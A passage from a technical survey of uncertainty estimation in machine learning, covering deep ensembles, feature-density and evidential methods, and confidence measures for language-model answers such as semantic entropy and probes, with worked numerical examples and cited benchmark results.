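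Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested the split on ImageNet with twelve methods, including deep ensembles. If the terms captured different things, they should often rank images differently, but their rank correlation was at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but the researchers estimated that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45.

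Part of the rest probably comes from the formula. Neither term can exceed the total, so when the averaged prediction is 0.99 in a two-class problem, both terms can be at most about 0.08 bits. A dataset with many easy images will therefore have many images that score low on both. The benchmark covered only two image datasets and fully trained models, so the terms may separate better when training data are scarce.

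Defenders of mutual information reply that it works well for a narrower purpose. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* treats both terms as estimates, from limited data, of the uncertainty that would remain or disappear with unlimited data. These estimates can be poor, which explains why they are entangled. Even so, choosing new examples to label by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy. The paper attributes this to mutual information tracking how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, which matters more for choosing examples than the long-run reduction in uncertainty.

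However, more data of the same kind may not resolve the networks' disagreement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can't always equal both the mutual information and the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. For example, a hidden switch might determine the answer but have no effect on any data of the usual kind. Measured by mutual information, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic. More ordinary data would not reduce it, but looking at the switch once would remove it.

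An ensemble also measures only one source of epistemic uncertainty, the randomness of training. Its members share a dataset, so their differences don't show how another sample of data would have changed their predictions. However, in the experiments in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), training randomness appeared to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty.

### Alternative measures

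Some researchers keep the ensemble but change the formula for measuring uncertainty. In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue that the entropy of the averaged prediction wrongly treats that average as the true model's prediction. Pairwise measures avoid the average by comparing members with each other. In the example with predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two randomly chosen members is 3.2 bits. If the predictions become 0.999 and 0.001, it rises to 5.0 bits, while the mutual information rises only from 0.92 to 0.99 bits. Pairwise divergence therefore distinguishes degrees of extreme disagreement, but a single overconfident member can dominate it.

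Another approach derives the measure from the loss. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) show that any strictly proper loss gives its own way to split total uncertainty into average member uncertainty and disagreement. Cross-entropy gives the entropy split. The Brier score gives a variance-like split, in which the 0.99 and 0.01 example has a total of 0.50, of which 0.48 is disagreement. The full decomposition also includes the gap between the model and reality, which is why an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Nobody can calculate this gap from the predictions alone. The paper also quotes Sale and others (2026), who defend the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty and blame its apparent failures on "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks".

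A credal set replaces the average of the members' predictions with a range. If three members give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, the set contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.8, and its width indicates the epistemic uncertainty. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that converting ensemble predictions to credal sets can substantially improve estimates of this uncertainty, but that the range still reflects only the members' different random initializations.

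None of these measures is best for every task. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, 2024) found that the best choice on familiar data depends on which model makes the final prediction, and that epistemic measures have limitations on unfamiliar data. Total entropy is a sensible default for catching errors, as it is with MC dropout, but mutual information is better supported for choosing examples to label.

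### Why larger networks disagree less

Suppose the members' probabilities for an input have a standard deviation of 0.2 around 0.5. If we group the members into sub-ensembles of four, the standard deviation of the groups' averages is 0.1, and with groups of sixteen it is 0.05. For small differences, mutual information is proportional to the variance, so it drops from about 0.12 bits to 0.03 and then 0.007. Members within each group still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages does not measure that disagreement.

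Kirsch (2024) calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. He divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve. As the groups grew, mutual information on house-number images shrank towards zero, and its AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. The number of groups also dropped from 24 to 2, so some of the decline may come from having fewer predictions to compare.

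His more speculative proposal is that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble of narrower ones, because each layer sums over many units. This has some theoretical support. Under certain conditions on initialisation and learning rate, infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, so their predictions do not differ. In an experiment with ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, widening the networks lowered mutual information on both digits and unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same.

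Lower disagreement doesn't always harm detection, because the ranking of inputs stays the same if disagreement shrinks by the same factor on every input. On MNIST, detection of the clothing images improved slightly with width. However, an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath, which Kirsch reproduced in part, found a significant deterioration on CIFAR-10. Using a fixed threshold causes a more predictable problem, since a cut-off chosen for small networks will flag too few inputs once wider networks replace them.

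Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide MNIST network to look for hidden disagreement. The sub-networks recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble, but their total entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's softmax entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit his explanation for the collapse but don't prove it.

### One larger network instead of several

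*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) raises the objection that a single larger network may match an ensemble. An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member, so comparing the two does not fairly test whether separate training matters. Results from a later benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues strengthen the objection. Most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC for detecting errors, even though that network was no larger than the others.

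An ensemble has two advantages over a single larger network. First, its members can be compared to separate disagreement from shared doubt, which a single network can't do, however accurate it is. This matters for choosing data to label, but less for someone who only needs a good probability. Second, five moderate networks can train on five separate machines, while one very large network may not fit on any of them. The two approaches can also be combined, since the accuracy–diversity advantage of training from separate starting points was greatest for the stronger networks in Fort and colleagues' tests. The useful comparison is between an ensemble and a larger network with the same total computation, both after temperature scaling.

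### Cheaper versions

BatchEnsemble stores one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member two short vectors, r and s. The member multiplies the weight in row i and column j by r_i s_j. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) sets out the main concern, that an efficient ensemble should capture distinct solutions, not just small variations on one.

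Shared-trunk ensembles run the early layers once and then branch into several separately initialised heads. Small heads add little computation, but all the heads depend on the same features, so their predictions are less diverse. Even so, in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, a shared network with several heads detected corrupted ImageNet images better than the other methods that produce a range of predictions. It did so only with the best-performing summary of its predictions. When scored with the entropy split, it performed about as well as an ordinary network.

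Distillation trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. Training takes longer, but each prediction then requires running only one network. Averaging discards the disagreement, however, so two ensembles that both average 0.5 would give the new network identical targets, even if their members disagree by different amounts.

Gillis and Trappenberg still consider full ensembles the gold standard. A version that needs less memory or computation therefore makes sense mainly when a full ensemble would use too much memory or respond too slowly, and after it has been tested against a single network on the intended task.

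### Ensemble size, cost and signs of failure

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one network, and M times as much storage. Five networks is a reasonable size for improving the predicted probabilities, but measuring disagreement may justify ten, because small ensembles underestimate it. When the members' predictions differ only slightly, the mutual information computed from five members is on average only 80% of what an unlimited number would give, and from ten it is 90%. A disagreement threshold chosen for one ensemble size should therefore not be reused for another.

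Recent results show that the benefit of ensembles varies greatly by field. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that operate on graphs, such as molecules or links between web pages. Image ensembles typically assign about 20% more likelihood to the test labels than a single network does, but the graph ensembles gained less than 1% on classification. Ensembles of ten networks performed almost the same as ensembles of five, and the gains were no larger under distribution shift.

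In medical imaging, practitioners often reuse the networks from cross-validation, each trained on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) finds that these are not a substitute for a deep ensemble, because their disagreement also reflects which examples each one was trained on. The paper recommends deep ensembles for detecting failures and referring cases to a person. Disagreement among cross-validation networks sometimes matched disagreement among human annotators better than a deep ensemble's did.

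A deep ensemble is a good choice when errors are costly, several training runs are affordable and future inputs may differ from the training data, a setting in which a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues favoured ensembles. If future inputs will resemble the held-out data, one network with temperature scaling may be enough. The main failures are visible on labelled data:

- One member is much worse than the others. In the molecular study, a single bad run spoiled an ensemble even with 6,996 training examples. Check each member's held-out loss before averaging, and retrain any outlier.
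- The members are too similar. If averaging barely improves NLL over a typical member, the extra networks add little.
- Disagreement doesn't help to find errors. Compare the AUROC of mutual information, total entropy and a single network's confidence.
- The average is underconfident. Averaging pulls probabilities away from 0 and 1, so members that are each well calibrated can form an ensemble that is not. As with MC dropout, fit any temperature to the averaged prediction.

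## Networks that report uncertainty in a single pass

MC dropout and deep ensembles need several runs per prediction, which can be too slow for a robot or a phone. Distance-based and evidential methods need only one. A distance-based method measures how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. An evidential method trains the network to output a distribution over the class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities.

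### Feature density

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector. An ordinary network uses this vector only to compute the logits, but the vector can also show that an input is unlike the training data.

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a feature vector z is for a class, relative to how much the class varies in each direction. If the class has mean μ and covariance Σ, then

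d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose a class has two independent features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the mean by 4 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second has d = √(2² + 1²) = 2.2. An input that differs by 2 in both features has d = √(1² + 4²) = 4.1, so it is more unusual, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is smaller.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, build a complete method (DDU) on this idea:

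1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which help to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.
2. Run the training set through it once and compute the mean and covariance of each class's features.
3. For a new input, add up the Gaussian densities of all the classes at its feature vector, weighted by class frequency. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar.
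4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax output to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

The method needs both the density and the softmax output. Clear and ambiguous handwritten digits had overlapping densities, so density alone would miss many errors on familiar inputs. The Gaussians also generally give poorly calibrated class probabilities, so the method takes its confidence from the softmax output. Temperature scaling can correct that confidence without affecting the density.

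Storing a covariance matrix for each class can be a problem, because 2,048 features and 1,000 classes require about 4.2 billion entries. An earlier method by Lee and others (2018) shares one matrix across all classes, which reduces this to about 4.2 million. Sharing also helps when a class has fewer training examples than features, because its own covariance matrix then has no inverse.

### Feature collapse

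A network trained with cross-entropy needs features that separate the training classes, and it can discard all other information about the input without raising its loss. If it separates cats from lorries by checking for fur, it may give a bear the same features as a cat. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. No density model fitted to those features can then detect that the bear is unfamiliar, because they don't contain the information that distinguishes it from a cat.

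The usual remedy is to train the network f so that distances between features stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small, irrelevant changes to an input from moving its features far.

Spectral normalisation provides the upper bound by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) states that one step of an iterative method per training batch is enough to estimate this value.

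Residual connections provide the lower bound. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where g is the block's learned correction. If g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is less than 1, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5, one block can at most halve a distance, but ten blocks in sequence could still shrink it to about a thousandth. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to how different two photographs are. The constraint therefore makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

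Mukhoti and colleagues tested feature density on ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unfamiliar photographs. The AUROC was 59% for a ResNet-50 and 63% for a wider ResNet, but only 52% for VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. An ensemble of three VGG-16 networks reached 57%. VGG-16 also lacked spectral normalisation, so this comparison doesn't show whether that or the lack of residual connections mattered more.

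### A Gaussian-process output layer

In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) argue that a network's predictions should become more uniform as inputs get further from the training data. When the training data give no information about an input, the true answer could be anything, and predicting equal probabilities for all classes gives the best worst-case Brier score.

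Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), combines spectral normalisation with a new output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. From the feature vector h, the layer computes φ = cos(Wh + b), where W and b are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts the output weights and the earlier layers. Each logit then has a variance of

v = φᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ,

where the rows of Ψ are the φ vectors of the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Suppose a new input's φ has length 1. If 99 training inputs have the same φ and the rest are perpendicular to it, v is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If every training input is perpendicular to it, v is 1. In that case the logits are also close to zero, because with weight decay the output weights are a combination of the training φ vectors. The final step shrinks the logits further as v increases, much as a last-layer Laplace approximation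 does.

In an experiment on two crescent-shaped classes, a network gave low confidence away from the crescents only when it combined SNGP's two changes, spectral normalisation and a Gaussian-process output layer. With spectral normalisation alone, the ordinary output layer still gave high confidence far from the data. Confidence was also too high with the Gaussian-process layer alone, because the network mapped unfamiliar points to the same features as familiar ones.

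### Comparisons with ensembles

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each method separated CIFAR-10 test images from images in three other collections. Their comparison includes DUQ, which measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest class centre. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Method | Runs | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy |
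|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 96.0% |
| DUQ | 1 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 94.6% |
| SNGP | 1 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 96.0% |
| DDU | 1 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 96.0% |
| Ensemble of five, total entropy | 5 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 96.6% |

DDU detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble, but the ensemble was more accurate. Density was also useful for choosing which examples to label. On handwritten digits, DDU needed 160 labelled examples to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for softmax entropy and 155 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble.

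These are the inventors' own results. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and DUQ highly for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they base this mainly on the DDU paper. They also cite a 2022 study by Postels and others, which found that such estimates depend heavily on architecture and training choices. Their rating is a good reason to try DDU, but it still needs to be tested on the intended network.

### Using a finished network

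Anyone with access to a trained network's features and training data can fit DDU's Gaussians without retraining the network. SNGP and DUQ both change how the network is trained. DDU's spectral normalisation does too, but Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections alone may already help considerably.

One way around feature collapse in a trained network is to use several layers, because earlier layers may keep information that the last one discards. Lee and others did this, though their method also altered the inputs and used unfamiliar examples for tuning. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes combining intermediate layers as an alternative to spectral normalisation. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that Mahalanobis distance at several scales worked best in a comparison that included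 evidential learning. It also found that centre loss, a training term that pulls each class's features together, made detection worse.

### Evidential networks

Evidential networks usually output a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. It has one positive parameter α_k per class, and these parameters act like counts. If they sum to S, the probability of class k has mean p_k = α_k/S and standard deviation √(p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)).

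With three classes, the counts (1, 1, 1) and (30, 30, 30) both give each class a probability of one third, but the standard deviation of each probability is 0.24 with the lower counts and 0.05 with the higher ones. Ten more observations of one class would raise its probability to 0.85 with the lower counts, but only to 0.40 with the higher ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) gives a similar example about restaurant reviews. A review with both praise and criticism should get high counts for both "positive" and "negative", while a sentence about deep learning should get low counts for both.

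Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a function such as ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. They call each output evidence and add 1 to get α_k. With K classes, the uncertainty is u = K/S, which is 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.03 for (30, 30, 30). The loss for one example is

Σ (y_k − p_k)² + Σ p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1) + λ × KL,

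where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first term is the Brier score and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. The KL term removes the evidence for the true class and measures how far the remaining distribution is from the flat one, (1, …, 1), so it penalises evidence for wrong classes. Its weight λ rises to 1 over the first ten epochs, because a strong penalty at the start could push the network towards the flat distribution too early.

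When Sensoy and colleagues rotated an image of a handwritten 1, the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply beyond about 50 degrees, while a softmax network still gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Prior networks, another version from 2018, are trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The target is a sharp distribution for familiar examples and a flat one for unfamiliar examples. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the networks' success depends on how well the unfamiliar training examples represent those that appear in use. Posterior networks don't need unfamiliar examples for training because they calculate the counts from the density of the features.

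### What determines the amount of evidence

The main criticism is that the training data don't determine how large the counts should be. If three classes are truly equally likely for an input, the first two terms of Sensoy and colleagues' loss add up to 0.83 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.67 for (30, 30, 30), whichever label the input has. The KL term is 0 for the first and about 3.8 for the second. The total loss is therefore lower for (30, 30, 30) if λ is below about 0.04 and lower for (1, 1, 1) if λ is above that, regardless of how many similar examples the training set contains.

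Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) explain the general problem in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A label is a random draw from the true class probabilities, so labels can be used to check predicted probabilities. But each input has only one true set of class probabilities, so there are no draws from which to learn a distribution over them. Without a penalty, the distribution that minimises the loss for a coin puts all its probability on the observed share of heads, even after a few tosses. If a penalty is added, its weight, λ, determines the result. In a simulation with ten tosses, the loss-minimising distribution had an entropy of 0 bits at λ = 0.00001 and 9.96 bits at λ = 10, out of a maximum of 9.97. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no meaningful loss of this kind seems to reward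 honest reporting of epistemic uncertainty.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the 2022 proofs but reached a similar conclusion by another route. For a widely used group of evidential losses, they prove that the best counts are

α_k = 1 + q_k/λ,

where q_k is the true probability of class k. With three equally likely classes, each count is 4.3 at λ = 0.1 and 34.3 at λ = 0.01, whatever the size of the training set. In their experiments, accuracy rose as the training set grew, but the networks' epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

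Evidential networks can still be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because that requires only a useful ranking of inputs by uncertainty. Shen and colleagues argue that training raises the total count on familiar inputs, so a low total suggests an unfamiliar one. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) likewise concludes that the uncertainties are meaningful only relative to one another. An uncertainty of 0.2 therefore has no fixed meaning, but it may be reasonable to send the inputs with the highest values to a person for review.

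### What defenders changed

Some revisions to evidential deep learning address practical faults in training. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (Pandey and Yu, 2023) shows that a network can't learn from examples to which it assigns zero evidence, and adds a term to the loss to correct this. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds feature density and spectral normalisation so that the output also depends on distance from the training data. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss from a variational bound and limits excessive evidence.

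Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that evidential uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data. They argue that it measures the spread of the class probabilities given one fixed set of weights, not uncertainty about the weights. As image corruption increased, evidential uncertainty followed a different trend from an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation makes the theory consistent, but it also means that an evidential network can't replace an ensemble for measuring the uncertainty that more data would remove.

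The revised method scored 92.6 at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers (100 is perfect), compared with 79.1 for the original method and 85.0 for R-EDL, a 2023 revision. At separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4, below R-EDL's 87.7. Results for the older methods came from earlier papers or published models, and the new method's scores varied by 5 to 6 points between runs.

Shen and colleagues recommend taking the uncertainty from several networks instead. They train networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Unlike ordinary distillation, this preserves the disagreement between the networks. The method was among the best at detecting both unfamiliar inputs and errors, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes a single pass, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble,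 plus the computation to train the final network.

Some users now treat evidential learning as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from clicks, rewards spread-out distributions and stops training early to keep them from shrinking to a single point. It presents the result as a useful proxy for uncertainty rather than an exact measure.

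### Choosing a method and spotting failure

For a residual network that is already trained, feature density is the best of these methods to try first, especially if the main concern is unfamiliar inputs. If retraining is possible, DDU gives separate numbers for unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs, while SNGP combines both into one set of probabilities. An evidential network makes sense when only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty matters and the network outperforms softmax confidence on the task. If the main problem is errors on familiar inputs, temperature scaling and softmax entropy are simpler.

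Four checks reveal the most likely failures:

- **Collapsed features.** Plot the densities of held-out inputs alongside those of some realistic unfamiliar ones. If they overlap heavily, try earlier layers or retrain with spectral normalisation.
- **Density that misses errors.** Compare its AUROC for detecting wrong answers with that of softmax entropy. A low score is normal if most errors come from ambiguous inputs.
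- **Evidence set by the penalty.** Retrain with λ ten times larger. If u changes greatly but accuracy doesn't, its absolute value is arbitrary.
- **Evidence that ignores the amount of data.** Train on a quarter of the data and then on all of it. If u stays the same on the test inputs while accuracy improves, it isn't measuring epistemic uncertainty.

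## Confidence in the answers of language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its softmax gives probabilities only for the next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact text, not the probability that the answer is right.

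### Why free text is harder

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 25% of the time. It is always right, but no single wording has a probability above 0.4. Token probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about the fact, and only the second matters to someone who wants to know whether the answer is true.

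Length makes an answer's total probability a less reliable measure of confidence, because the probability falls as tokens are added. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of 0.36, and one of 200 such tokens has a probability of 0.00004. The usual solution is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 in both cases. But the mean can obscure a low probability for an important token. If a 20-token sentence contains a name with a probability of 0.3 and every other token has a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.93.

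Deciding which answers are right is also harder. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that some studies require an exact match with a reference answer while others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the results as if the studies had measured the same thing. Many benchmarks avoid the problem by using multiple-choice or numerical questions, and others use a second language model to judge the answers.

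### Token probabilities and self-assessment

Token probabilities work best when the whole answer is one token. For a multiple-choice question, the system can rescale the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to sum to one, which makes the model an ordinary classifier. This needs no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. However, the percentage is also generated text, and it may not depend on how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this on mathematical problems by hiding parts of the preceding reasoning from two vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Their stated confidence fell slightly as more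 of the reasoning was hidden, then rose again when all of it was hidden.

A related method estimates confidence from hedging words in the answer, such as "probably" or "might". A second language model converts the answer's wording into a numerical score. This requires an additional run, and the score depends on how the second model interprets each phrase.

Kadavath and others (2022) proposed showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence, known as P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token A. Because the judgment is a single token, the many possible wordings of the answer no longer split the probability. The method requires one more short run of the model and access to token probabilities, and it fails if those probabilities are unreliable.

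### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. One way to estimate confidence is to generate perhaps ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. This method requires only the text of the answers, but generating ten takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

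Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and others used it in a 2024 paper to detect made-up answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other, which a language model can check. Suppose ten answers about where a composer died all have different wordings, but six mean Vienna, three mean Prague and one means Salzburg. The semantic entropy is

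−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1.30 bits.

Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. This would be true even if all ten answers meant Vienna, in which case the semantic entropy would be zero. A system with access to token probabilities can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting it once.

Entropy and agreement can rank questions differently. If six of ten answers mean Vienna, agreement is 60% whether the other four name the same city or four different ones, but entropy is higher in the second case, at 1.77 bits. Agreement is a percentage, so it can be compared directly with accuracy, whereas entropy must first be converted to a probability using labelled examples. Entropy also describes the question as a whole, so it is the same whether the system prints "Vienna" or "Salzburg".

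Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model would answer "Vienna" 60% of the time in the long run, the share among ten samples has a standard error of 15 percentage points. More samples reduce this error, but they don't solve the more serious problem that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, with 100% agreement and zero semantic entropy.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. Training one requires access to the activations and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation.

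Liang and colleagues explain why probes might have an advantage. Each component of a language model adds to a shared vector, the hidden state. The final layer turns the hidden state into token probabilities, which determine how often the model produces each meaning. Both steps can discard information, because different hidden states can give the same token probabilities and different wordings can have the same meaning. In principle, the hidden state therefore carries at least as much information about correctness as the sampled answers.

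In practice, adding information from inside a language model only slightly improved predictions of whether its answers were correct. One study trained probes for three models with seven or eight billion parameters, starting with features from 20 sampled answers and then adding information from further inside the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.871 with the meanings of the sampled answers alone. It rose to 0.884 after adding token probabilities, 0.908 after adding hidden states and 0.910 after adding the updates from individual components. For the other two models, the total gain on factual questions was at most 0.02. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which sampling tends to miss.

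Every probe in this experiment also had the features from the 20 samples, so the experiment measures how much activations add to sampling, not how well a probe performs when it replaces sampling. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 80 models, mentions training probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single run, which takes less compute.

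| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated percentage | Text | A few tokens |
| Hedging words | Text | One run of a second model |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short run |
| Agreement among ten samples | Text | Nine more answers, plus grouping |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | Text | Nine more answers, plus up to 90 checks of whether one answer implies another |
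| Probe | Activations and labelled answers | Almost none after training |

### Large comparisons

In that 80-model study, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that need only one answer per question: the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a stated percentage and hedging words. The models had 0.6 to 671 billion parameters and answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. Hedging words gave the best results on average, with ECE and AUROC both roughly 10% better than the next-best method's.

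Part of this advantage may be due to the token score being a weak baseline. The models wrote out short reasoning before answering, and the token score was averaged over the whole response, so it included much uncertainty about wording. Some small models also ranked surprisingly well on AUROC because they often ignored the instructions. The judging model rated such responses as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The researchers had checked the judging model only in a small experiment.

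The study found that larger models generally had better confidence estimates, the opposite of the 2017 result for image classifiers. Letting a model reason at length reduced the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Accuracy did not reliably indicate calibration. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had reliable confidence estimates even though its accuracy was about 15 points lower.

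Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, included sampling and reached a different conclusion. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models to questions in science and mathematics, with ten responses per prompt. On the hardest dataset, the average response was 2,403 tokens long. They applied four methods to the same responses:

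- Stated percentages clustered at a few high values and had no visible relation to accuracy in ordinary instruction-tuned models. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.
- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether or not the answer was right.
- A method that multiplies token confidences, after checking which alternative tokens would change the meaning, gave values close to zero for all long answers.
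- Agreement among the ten responses was well calibrated across models and datasets.

This extends to long reasoning what Nakkiran and colleagues found for short answers. All of the benchmark's questions had multiple-choice or numerical answers, which makes equivalent answers easy to group. With open-ended text, a system may group different answers together or separate equivalent ones.

In a smaller study, however, stated confidence did better than agreement between samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 100 TriviaQA questions with models from two families. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Three samples also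 allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties.

The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement. A stated percentage can rank short factual answers well, especially with a strong model, but seems far less useful after long reasoning. Sampling can also mislead on factual questions. In Meyer and colleagues' study, all the samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

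### Questions with several right answers or an unclear meaning

All these methods assume that a question has one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests what happens when this assumption fails. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third omits so much context that the right response is to ask for clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models and scored how well each method's uncertainty identified poor answers. A score of 0 is equivalent to discarding answers at random, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

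| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated percentage | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse when questions could have several right answers or were unclear, although a few improved slightly for individual models. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was the best method when there was one right answer but lost much of its advantage in the other settings.

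A model can look too uncertain when a question has several right answers. If a question asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model might name each faction in five of ten samples. Agreement between samples is then 50% and semantic entropy is 1 bit, even though every answer is right. With N equally likely right answers, each has a probability of only 1/N.

Unclear questions, by contrast, often produced high agreement across samples even though they had no single answer. The models almost never asked for clarification, but chose one interpretation and often kept to it. Some models' stated percentages identified these questions better than the other methods did. Even on questions with one right answer, the quality of stated percentages ranged from 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.855 for GPT-4.1.

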